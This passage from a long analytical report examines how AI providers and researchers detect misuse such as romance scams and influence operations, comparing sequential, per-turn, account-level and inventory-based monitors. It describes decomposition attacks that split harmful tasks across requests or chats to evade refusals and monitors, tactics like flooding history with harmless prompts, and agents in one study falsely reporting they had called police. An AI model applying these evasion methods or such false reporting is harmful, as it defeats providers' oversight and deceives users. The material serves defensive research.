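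Outside tips have been important in the scam cases. OpenAI began investigating an earlier Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT to translate messages for a fake-job scam, after a tip from Meta (OpenAI, 2025). In another case, the scammers sent one of their bulk text messages to an OpenAI investigator. A messaging service can notice one account approaching many strangers, and it receives complaints from them. The AI provider can see what the sender asked for while writing to them. Either company's evidence may be too weak to justify a ban until it is combined with the other's.

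Investigators can also use data that never enters the model's context window. Network records or a shared payment card may connect accounts whose requests have nothing in common, although OpenAI mentions neither in its account of Poipet. Rules on retaining and sharing user data limit how much a provider can use this approach.

Human investigators mainly add evidence of intent. In a case that OpenAI calls "False Witness", scammers posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. They mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. A real firm with foreign clients would ask for the same, so investigators could not have identified the scam from the wording of the requests. They looked up the firms and found no evidence of state bar licences, and street addresses that do not appear to exist.

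Investigators who follow a lead beyond the assistant can also uncover far more than it helped to make. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. The company said it had started with some AI-generated social media posts, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The posts led to a website full of copied academic work that ChatGPT had not written. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the institute listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, her own employer, and that none of them had heard of it.

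Investigations take time, and more people are harmed in the meantime. OpenAI estimates that Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, so another month of investigation could have meant hundreds more victims. The Poipet network may have reached hundreds of targets before the ban. Antoniuk dates the Iranian group's known articles from July 2025 to October 2026, the month OpenAI published its findings, but it is unclear when the group began using ChatGPT.

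Banning an account takes the assistant away from captive workers as well as their bosses. OpenAI acknowledges that people who run scams can themselves be victims of trafficking, and some of the Poipet conversations concerned workers trying to get out. The company shared information with the authorities, but it is not publicly known whether that helped anyone leave a compound.

### Why only the catches are public

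OpenAI publishes these cases because scammers and propagandists move between platforms and AI models, so each company sees only part of their activity. In the Poipet report, it also argues that to disrupt scams effectively, companies have to target the criminal organisations behind them as well as the messages to victims. There is some evidence that sharing information works. Meta disrupted activity related to the Burke Institute on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, uses this case to argue that AI companies see things that governments and social media platforms may not, and should report as routinely as social media companies do.

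Nobody can report the campaigns they missed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's total as 30 covert influence operations exposed in two and a half years, or about one a month. That is an excellent record if there were 40 such operations in that time and a very poor one if there were 4,000. The reports would read the same in both cases, so they give no estimate of recall. They also don't show precision, the share of flagged cases that really are campaigns, because a mistaken ban does not become a case study.

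A rising number of bans doesn't necessarily mean that misuse is rising. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses company disclosures to build an index of AI incidents, cautions that Anthropic's ban figures reflect its investment in safety tools. A company that hires more investigators will ban more accounts even if misuse stays level.

Companies also choose which findings to publish. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a blog post about hacking, credits providers' logs with exposing a large state-backed attack campaign but objects that providers share findings "only when it is in their interest". It adds that attackers can split their work among several providers or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. Both points apply at least as well to romance scams, which need less capable models than hacking does.

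OpenAI had a clear stake in what it reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One of the two Chinese-linked groups in the report campaigned against data centres, and the other had ties to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledged that neither campaign drew much engagement, but devoted a whole report to them because it considers AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. It also sells the product that the infrastructure supports. This doesn't make the findings false, but a scam network that embarrassed nobody in the industry might have received less attention.

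Unlike the Poipet account, that report describes what the model declined to do. The model refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When another user asked it to design a system for monitoring public opinion online, it gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI can evidently disclose such details without ruining an investigation.

Brandt's proposal for regular reporting would be more useful if every report had to give the number of accounts, the time from first request to ban, the requests the model refused, and the number of accounts investigators examined and cleared. Outsiders could then judge how quickly a provider acts and how often it suspects the wrong people. They still could not tell how many campaigns it misses. Measuring that requires placing known campaigns among ordinary traffic and counting how many the detector finds.

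## Reading the whole conversation: the DecomposedHarm monitor

Researchers have made such counts with artificial campaigns. The most favourable setting for a monitor is a single conversation containing every piece of the plan.

Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built a sequential monitor for this setting and presented it at ICLR 2026. After each request, the monitor gives a small language model a list of everything the user has asked for so far. The model estimates the probability that the requests together serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. Otherwise, the assistant answers the request.

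If the operator courting the widow used a single chat throughout, the monitor would evaluate only his greeting on day 1. By day 20, it would evaluate the question about deposits together with the polished reply, the pasted courtship messages and the warm letter.

### What the dataset contains

Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 tasks. These involve answering questions, generating images, or acting as an agent, which means using tools such as email and a web browser. Each task has a version split into steps that look benign. The researchers adapted the agent tasks from harmful ones in AgentHarm, an earlier safety benchmark, and people checked the split versions.

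Attacks that split a harmful task into pieces succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which introduces a similar benchmark called DecompBench, found the same pattern in other agents, which often refused a harmful task when given the whole thing but refused much less often when it came in pieces.

The agent part of DecomposedHarm has 582 harmful sequences, usually of about seven requests, and 583 harmless ones. In one harmful sequence, the user asks the agent to research a company's staff portal, then to write a notice in the style of its IT department, and eventually has it collect employees' passwords. No request mentions theft, but the sequence is much less well disguised than the operator's translated greeting. Some requests look odd on their own, and anyone reading them in order would soon recognise a phishing campaign.

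### How much the history adds

Yueh-Han and colleagues report that their best small monitor stopped 93% of the attacks. It beat Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when they inserted many random tasks and used an automated attacker to look for weaknesses. They conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

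Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested the idea on the agent sequences. They had Google's Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. Nine models then served as monitors in two versions, one that read only the agent's current message and one that read the whole conversation up to that point. For each monitor, the researchers chose a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless sequences.

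The whole-conversation version did better with every model. Recall rose from 90.0% to 96.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 80.7% to 97.5% with Gemma 4. Even a model with two billion parameters reached 88.3% recall when it had the history, which supports the claim that a monitor can be effective and cheap to run.

The figures without history are surprisingly high, though, because a monitor reading one message at a time needs only one suspicious message per sequence, and most of these sequences contain one. If every message were innocent, the monitor should do little better than chance. The operator's five requests contain no suspicious message, so the benchmark probably understates how much history matters for a careful campaign and overstates how many such campaigns a monitor would catch.

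Unrelated requests did little to hide the attacks. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half, and recall fell by only one to five percentage points for the monitors they ran on Gemma 4. A monitor can evidently ignore a recipe request between two steps of a phishing campaign. Romance scams are different because the harmless-looking conversation is part of the attack rather than an unrelated interruption.

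### False alarms and early alarms

A 10% false-positive rate is far too high for a service with hundreds of millions of users. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many harmless sequences had the highest possible score. With Yueh-Han and colleagues' own prompts that include worked examples, the monitor gave that score to between 10% and 31% of harmless sequences on Gemma 4.

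The monitor also tends to flag early. With a threshold set in advance, the whole-conversation monitor on Gemma 4 raised its first flag before the agent's first harmful action in 89% of harmful sequences. Yueh-Han and colleagues give full credit for these early flags, even on the first request. Pramod and colleagues give no credit for them, arguing that a flag on harmless early steps interrupts the agent for no good reason.

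The early flags look better for fraud. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them, from three monitors, and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message. They don't count an unsent draft as harm because their agent sends messages itself. But a scammer who uses a chat assistant sends the message himself, so the assistant's last chance to refuse is when he asks for the draft.

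Compute could become a problem in long chats. The monitor rereads the whole conversation each time it runs, so the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the chat's length. Asking it to reason at length before scoring takes even more compute. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6, this made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long and detection slightly worse.

### TurnGate: reading the answer before the user does

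Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor reads the user's requests but not the assistant's answers. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *One Turn Too Late* that the danger often depends on the answer. The same question about a chemical could get a general overview or usable instructions, and a monitor that reads only questions can't distinguish the two cases. Their monitor, TurnGate, holds back each proposed answer, reads it together with the conversation so far, and either lets it through or replaces it with a refusal.

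TurnGate aims to block the first answer that completes a harmful capability. Shen and colleagues define that turn as

t* = min { t : Suff(hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ; g) = 1 }

Here h is the conversation already delivered, q the new question, r the proposed answer and g the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with everything in the conversation, including r. Blocking before t* withholds an answer that was not yet enough to cause harm, and blocking after t* is too late. A harmless conversation has no t*. TurnGate does not receive g when it runs, so it has to learn from examples to recognize when t* is approaching.

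For those examples, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions, adapting its approach to the answers. This produced 8,000 harmful dialogues, and they generated another 8,000 that used similar technical vocabulary for legitimate purposes. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at t* and penalise it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless dialogue.

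The test dialogues were based on goals the model had not been trained on. In the table, a harmful dialogue counts as missed if the monitor had not blocked it by t*.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmless dialogues blocked | Harmful dialogues missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Conversation and proposed answer | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | Conversation and proposed answer | 17.4% | 78.7% |
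| Sequential monitor on GPT-5.2 | The user's requests | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| TurnGate | Conversation and proposed answer | 16.6% | 17.7% |

The sequential monitor did much worse here than on its own dataset, DecomposedHarm. The harmless sequences in DecomposedHarm are ordinary multi-step tasks, whereas the ones here are nearly matched to the harmful requests. Decomposition looks easy to detect when the harmless requests are about something else. In one example here, a user asked three academic questions about the sociology of drug trafficking. The sequential monitor blocked the second question, and two other monitors each blocked a different one.

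TurnGate is clearly better, but reading the proposed answers can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.2 also received them and missed nearly four in five harmful dialogues. Training on the exact turn seems to have mattered more, but it transfers only partly. A version trained on chemistry alone missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity dialogues. In tests on other benchmarks, TurnGate reduced successful attacks in ten of twelve categories, and "economic harm" was one of the two exceptions.

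Attackers also succeed more often when they can start again after each refusal. Their success rate rose from 26% after one round of five attempts to nearly 68% after five rounds.

TurnGate is best suited to the technical parts of a scam. In Shen and colleagues' example, a user asks two general questions about securing cryptocurrency transactions and then asks how to apply the answers to a phishing site. TurnGate blocked the third answer. Building a fake trading platform involves a similar point, when the code becomes usable, but the courtship has none because each message helps the operator as soon as he sends it.

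That also makes a slower design a poor fit. *THRD* (2026) evaluates each answer after the user has received it and uses the verdict at the next turn, on the reasoning that one partly helpful answer rarely causes all the harm. But by the next turn, a scammer would already have sent the message.

### Can a model recognise manipulation when it reads it?

A monitor for romance fraud would have to recognise deception in a friendly dialogue rather than a missing piece of technical knowledge. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models can recognise such deception from the target's side.

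In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and victim against one another in English and Chinese. The dialogues covered ten types of scam, based on categories from China's Ministry of Public Security. Each of the 18,648 dialogues ran for at most ten turns, and two people checked each outcome. The scammer reached its goal in only 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. The victim explicitly identified the scam in 37.9% of the Chinese dialogues and 32.6% of the English ones.

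This result is less reassuring than it looks because the instructions had told the victim model that it was an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation. A lonely person who meets an engineer online gets no such warning. Every dialogue was also a scam, so the experiment can't measure how often the same models would accuse an honest stranger.

The scammer's side of the experiment bears more directly on refusal. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to write scam content at the first turn. Even among the eight models that passed this screening, at least a fifth of the dialogues broke down, mostly because safety rules stopped a model from continuing. The instructions described the scam these models were carrying out, a detail a real operator would leave out.

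In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to diagnose what was wrong in a conversation as well as warn about it. They wrote 300 conversations about renting a home. Sixty were legitimate, and each of the others had exactly one problem, such as a contact who was an impostor or a real agent with no control over that flat. The models followed each conversation in up to five steps. At each step they chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the part of the story that had failed.

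No model explicitly approved an unsafe payment or document request, but the share of scams in which a model intervened at all ranged from 0% to 96.3%. Models that intervened often named the wrong problem, and some identified the right one but took no protective action. A generic warning may still save the renter's deposit, but a vague suspicion is a much weaker basis for action when an assistant is deciding whether its own user is a fraudster.

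In *SEA* (2026), He, Han and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated user's money and data, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play callers who invented emergencies or impersonated relatives. On the Chinese tasks, the caller obtained money or sensitive information from GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases and from Qwen3-8B, a small older model, in 84.3%. None of the untrained models checked more than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Some falsely reported that they had called the police.

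A safety instruction cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, although the rate was 45.0% when the caller also inserted commands to the agent into the conversation. The model could evidently resist but did not always do so unprompted. That gives some hope for an assistant on the operator's side, which could also be instructed to look for a scam. GPT-5.4 also played the swindler in this study, while the GPT models in Yuan and colleagues' screening had refused, so whether a model refuses to write scam messages may depend heavily on how the request is set up.

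These results apply only partly to the operator's assistant. A protective model can assume that its user is the possible victim, and a mistaken warning does that user little harm. The operator's assistant would have to suspect the person it is helping, and a mistaken accusation would insult a customer. *HRGuard* (2026), a safeguard against relationship manipulation, scores the two cases differently. The main failure in an attacker's dialogue is giving harmful help, while the aim in a victim's is to help them recognise the risk and set boundaries. An assistant therefore has to identify which kind of dialogue it is in before it can respond correctly.

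### Asking what the message is for

The obvious way to find out is to ask the user. Shen and colleagues mention clarifying questions as a possible extension of TurnGate but did not test them, so the case for asking rests on reasoning rather than test results.

An honest user can answer a question about their purpose in a few seconds, whereas a refusal leaves them with no help. A scammer can easily lie and say "it's for a friend", but even a false answer gives the model a stated purpose to compare with later requests. If the operator says on day 5 that he is writing to his fiancée, and on day 11 pastes in a chat in which the same persona is courting a different woman, the model can detect the contradiction.

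Some scammers will answer carelessly, and others will go elsewhere, which at least slows them down. An untruthful answer might do harm if the model treats it as permission and helps more freely. The model should therefore use the answer as one more piece of evidence and keep reading the conversation.

An assistant shouldn't ask every user to justify their requests. A man writing to a bereaved friend shouldn't have to explain his condolences, and people asked every day would soon type anything to get past the question. Asking makes sense when the conversation already contains a reason to ask, such as one persona writing love letters to two people, or a request to bring up an investment and keep it secret from the family.

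The assistant can also adjust its help without deciding whether the user is lying. If a user asks for a message about an investment to someone they met online, the assistant could explain the risks and suggest that the recipient get independent advice before paying anything. An honest user loses very little, though a scammer can delete the suggestion.

Within one conversation, a model can refuse an openly fraudulent request, notice a pattern that builds up over many requests, ask about it, and change what it is willing to write. It may not need a separate monitor to look for the pattern, since *TRACE* (2026) has the model reason through the dialogue for signs of manipulation before it answers each turn. In a romance scam, the model will often have to act on a suspicion it can't confirm.

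### What a new chat takes away

Both the sequential monitor and TurnGate start from an empty history when the user opens a new chat. If the operator sends his five requests in five chats, the sequential monitor sees only one request at a time and judges each alone. TurnGate can't account for what he learned in earlier chats, so t* may not occur in any of them. The assistant also loses whatever he said about his purpose, so he can state a different one in each chat.

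*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) found the same limit in a study of hateful stories that users build from a series of harmless-looking image requests. A monitor that read the accumulated requests achieved high recall with very few false alarms, but only a provider that keeps the full session can run such a monitor. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that monitors retain the links between the turns they observe and that evaluations report how much of the interaction the monitor could read.

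An operator can open a new chat with one click, but a monitor outside the model can still link his chats as long as he stays logged in to the same account.

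## Reading one user's history: the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues tested what a monitor can do with the history of a single account. Their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, first released in June 2025 and later revised, is a procedure for generating dangerous questions, which they used to measure how often an attacker gets answers and how well a defender can detect the attempt. As in Jones and colleagues' tests, the attacker uses a weak, unguarded model together with a strong, guarded one.

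The questions are about biology and, in a smaller set, hacking. None is about fraud, so the results apply to romance scams only by analogy. The analogy is stronger for the detection method than for the measure of harm.

### Misuse uplift

An attacker who extracts a dangerous answer from ChatGPT has gained little if a free model on his laptop would have told him the same thing. Brown and colleagues therefore measure misuse uplift, the extra success that the strong model provides:

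Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 25 of 100 tasks alone and the two models together complete 45, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

The measure needs questions that the weak model can't already answer, because otherwise there is little room for uplift, and that the strong model refuses, because otherwise the attacker has no reason to split them up. Many older tests fail at least one of these requirements. Most of the models the researchers tried scored above 80% on the relevant tasks from HarmBench, a standard safety test, after a simple jailbreak. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, without refusing. Glukhov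 and colleagues measured leakage on WMDP questions, so their figures are weaker evidence that decomposition gets past a model's own refusals than they first appear.

To find better questions, Brown and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, which produced 4,800 candidates (an appendix gives 7,500, over three rounds). They kept the 4,042 on which three capable models agreed about the answer, and then the 1,227 that Claude refused. From these they selected questions that weak models got wrong in at least four runs out of five, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the 4,800. Because they used agreement between models instead of a checked answer key, some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

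The last filter guarantees that weak models do badly, so the benchmark measures how much a strong model can add on unusually hard questions. That may be much more than it adds on a typical dangerous question.

GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when the attacker asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Decomposition raised this to 45.3%, and an improved version raised it to 50.6%. The best conventional jailbreak reached 18.7%. The rise from 1.3% exaggerates the attacker's gain, because a refusal scores zero while a guess among four options is right about a quarter of the time. Compared with guessing, which is roughly how well the weak model did, decomposition added 20 to 26 points.

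How much GPT-5's help adds also depends on the attacker's own model. With Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, the attacker answered 73% of the questions both with and without GPT-5's help.

The operator's letter to the widow would fail both tests for inclusion in such a benchmark, because the strong model would agree to write it and a weak one could write it too. His uplift probably comes from convenience. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider's faster hardware and built-in tools can help even an attacker who owns an identical model. A scam worker running dozens of conversations has good reason to want speed, which accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure.

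### Scoring one prompt at a time

The first detection test measured whether a filter could recognise the individual pieces of a dangerous question. The harmful examples were pieces of the 50 refused questions, and the harmless ones were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models answer. Both kinds are short technical questions on similar subjects, so they are much harder to tell apart than questions about dangerous biology and questions about cooking.

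The researchers report AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Decomposed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as supplied | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 after training on the attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Llama Guard 3 is the Meta filter that caught most of the tax scams and almost none of the romance scams in the compound study. Here, without extra training, it ranked only 60% of decomposed pairs correctly. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the examples, which came from the same attacking model used in the test. This gave it an advantage, since a real defender rarely has labelled samples of the attack in advance. Even so, the trained filter was not much better at recognising decomposed prompts than the untrained one was at recognising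 jailbreaks.

These pieces were also less innocuous than the operator's requests. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, refusing the rest. A provider could treat a run of refusals on one account as a warning, but the operator's five requests would produce none.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

A simple stateful monitor rereads as many of a user's latest prompts as fit in its context window, which Brown and colleagues assume is about 30. This works when half of an attacker's prompts are harmful, but everyday requests gradually push older prompts out of the window. An attacker can send harmless prompts to speed this up.

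Their alternative chooses which prompts to keep by score instead of by date. The trained Llama Guard scores every prompt, and the monitor stores each user's 30 most suspicious, whichever chats they came from. When a new prompt arrives, a classifier processes the stored ones, starting with the most suspicious, and predicts whether the user is an attacker. If it flags the user, the service denies further requests.

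Suppose the buffer holds only three prompts, and the operator keeps using his account for ordinary tasks after day 20. The scores below are invented.

| Day | Request | Score | Among the last three? | Among the three most suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translate a greeting | 0.05 | No | No |
| 5 | Polish a reply | 0.08 | No | No |
| 11 | Summarise a pasted chat | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| 16 | Draft a warm answer to someone who feels low | 0.15 | No | Yes |
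| 20 | Explain a deposit into a trading account | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| 21 | Suggest a recipe | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| 22 | Plan a train journey | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| 23 | Fix a spreadsheet formula | 0.02 | Yes | No |

By day 23, a monitor that keeps recent prompts holds only those about a recipe, a train journey and a spreadsheet. The suspicion-based buffer holds the prompts about the courtship and the deposit, although none scored high enough on its own to justify blocking. An honest user could fill the buffer with the same three prompts, so the classifier still has to determine whether together they indicate misuse.

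The weak point is the score that decides which prompts to keep. If the operator had also asked how to get into a locked phone (0.50) and how many of his mother's sleeping tablets are safe (0.45), those two prompts would have displaced the deposit and the warm letter. Brown and colleagues assume that harmful prompts will on average look worse than most harmless ones. That is reasonable for dangerous biology, but in a romance scam the most important prompts may look the kindest. This is less of a problem with a buffer of 30 prompts than with a buffer of three. For a user with only a few dozen prompts, it hardly matters whether the buffer keeps the most recent or the most suspicious, because a monitor can read nearly all of them.

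### What the buffer gains, and at what precision

Reading the buffer raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, which has eight billion parameters, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at judging a collection of them, which suggests that interpreting a history takes a different ability from spotting a bad request. Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might gain more. The method adds little overhead, since it stores a few prompts per user and needs one extra model call.

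The users in this test were artificial. The researchers built each history by drawing between 10 and 400 prompts at random, and for an attacker, each prompt had a set probability of coming from the harmful pool. In a real campaign, later requests depend on earlier ones. A monitor might find that coherence useful, but these random histories contained little of it. The AUC figures also don't measure how early the monitor flags an attacker, although the researchers define success as flagging the attacker before he finishes.

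Harmless traffic lowers the detectors' precision. Brown and colleagues varied the harmful share of an attacker's traffic and set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of the attacker's prompts that are harmful | Precision, single prompts | Precision, suspicious-prompt buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
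| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The researchers conclude that the buffer "dramatically outperforms" single-prompt scoring. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because the buffer's figures count users while the single-prompt figures appear to count prompts. The single-prompt figures stay close to the share of prompts that are harmful, which is what a detector would get by flagging everything. A detector can look far better on users simply because attackers make up a larger share of users than harmful prompts do of prompts.

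The bottom row is also odd because, if one prompt in 4,000 is harmful, at least nine in ten attackers with histories of up to 400 prompts would have sent no harmful prompts, so no detector could identify them. Either the researchers used much longer histories here, or the 17.4% mostly reflects the share of simulated users who were attackers. The rise in AUC is better evidence that the buffer helps.

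Even taken at face value, a precision of 13% to 19% means that the monitor flags between four and seven honest users for every attacker it catches. (As in the compound study, the paper's "false positive rate" is the share of flags that are wrong.) Attackers are almost certainly rarer on a real service than in this test, which would lower precision further. The proposed response, denying all further requests, is therefore too harsh when most flags are wrong. Having a stronger model review the case, or asking the user a question, would do much less damage to honest users.

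The design also assumes that each person uses only one account. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between accounts, though opening and verifying new ones takes time and money.

### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

An assistant's own memory also carries notes between chats, and it is no longer limited to subscribers. Anthropic extended memory to free Claude users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026), and ChatGPT's free plan already had it.

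Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told it. So ChatGPT might well note, unprompted, that the operator is close to a widow abroad. Anthropic says Claude's memory can also include the people in a user's life.

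It is less certain whether the assistant will recall the note at the right moment. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall was 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025. Those figures measure recall of facts useful to the user, but a fraud monitor would need details that no helpful assistant needs, such as a persona being a widower last week and divorced today.

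Anthropic deliberately keeps some of the most relevant information out of Claude's memory. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store criminal history or anything that violates the company's usage policy, even for users who have switched on memory for sensitive topics. This prevents a scammer from saving a scheme as context for the next chat, but it also means that if Claude recognises a scam in one chat, its memory should contain no record of it in a later one. Anthropic may still keep conversations that its safety systems have flagged, but those records are separate from the notes Claude uses when it answers.

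Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes Claude made from it, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about ChatGPT's saved memories. An operator who deletes the chat with the widow's messages might therefore leave a trace. But he also controls the notes, so a defence that relied on them would mainly catch careless people.

### Notes and limits meant for safety

OpenAI's safety summaries are closer to a real stateful defence, because they don't depend on the user's memory settings and, according to OpenAI's help page, can apply even in a temporary chat. Within one long conversation, related updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm but by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. Without the underlying rates, we can't tell from these gains which setting is now safer.

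OpenAI also assessed the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. This is encouraging for honest users, most of whom would presumably have no note. The lower accuracy score is more worrying for the few who do. If a note mistakenly said that someone seemed to be deceiving a partner, the assistant could be wary of that person in every later chat until the note expired.

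In the autumn OpenAI announced another rule that depends on a user's history. When recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A pause is milder than a ban and easier to reverse, so it suits evidence that accumulates slowly and may be wrong.

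Account-level monitoring goes further in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. An account that passes a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict particular capabilities, or suspend it. The basic idea is the same as in Brown and colleagues' defence, but with a wider choice of responses. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag some valuable defensive work. The description of this process gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't compare it with the buffer.

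Some scam compounds now use software that sends many people's requests through one developer's account, and the same document describes a partial solution. A developer can attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole application. Honest developers have good reason to do this, but companies that build chat software for scammers don't. Still, the lack of identifiers on a large volume of romantic messages might itself justify a closer look.

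None of these published safety measures targets romance fraud. If OpenAI extended safety summaries to it, the assistant could have a short note on day 20 that the user writes as an engineer abroad to a recently bereaved woman he has never met. That note would be more useful to the assistant than 30 stored prompts.

But a model would first have to decide that the friendly chat on day 11 was worth noting. The suspicious-prompt buffer has the same problem, because it can lose any request that looks harmless when it arrives. A monitor could instead record what the user has already obtained, no matter how harmless each request looked.

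## Counting what a user has obtained: the Magnet detector

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a detector that keeps this kind of record. It lists what the assistant has produced for a user across all the chats on one account, and ignores what the user says they want. They call each useful product a capability. A login page or the text of an email can be a capability if it could form part of a larger attack.

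Their reason is that users can easily fake a purpose. Anyone can write that a request is for a class project, and a detector that relies on stated intent fails once a user finds a convincing excuse. The product is harder to disguise, because a login page has to work as one whatever the user said it was for.

### How the inventory fills up

Experts first write a list of components and decide which ones each type of attack requires. For every session, a language model reads the assistant's output, without the user's requests, and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). This gives session j a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ. Magnet merges the rows with a logical OR, which puts a 1 wherever any session had a 1:

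V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

V is the user's inventory after m sessions. Magnet flags the user once V contains a fixed fraction of the components that any one attack requires.

Suppose the experts decide that a phishing kit has four components, and the provider sets the fraction at three quarters. A user then has three chats:

| | Login page | Email template | Hosting instructions | Target's contact details |
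|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1: code for a login page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2: a password-reset email | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3: how to put a website online | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the second session the user has two of the four components, and Magnet flags the account after the third. The flag includes the reason, "three of the four components of a phishing kit", which a human reviewer can check. A detector that read each session separately would find only ordinary web work in all three.

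The inventory doesn't depend on the order of the sessions or the time between them. It also stays the same if the user obtains a second login page or a hundred recipes. In Brown and colleagues' buffer of suspicious prompts, by contrast, new entries can push out old ones.

Magnet checks answers after the assistant has written them, so by the time it flags this user, they may already have the third component. Setting the fraction below 100% at least gives the provider a chance to withhold the fourth component.

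### One prompt, one chat or many chats

Isak and Dressman also measured how much an attacker gains by spreading a project over several chats. They chose two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, and split each into a fixed list of smaller tasks. They delivered the same tasks in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single chat, or each in a new chat. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, running each combination of model, project and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. An AI judge scored the combined results against a checklist.

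The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one chat and 37.4% with many chats. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the tasks were spread more widely. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model is better at recognising a harmful project when it can see all of it. But the version with many chats may also have given the attacker more attempts, which could explain part of the rise. In that version, a second model playing the attacker kept talking to the assistant until each piece was finished.

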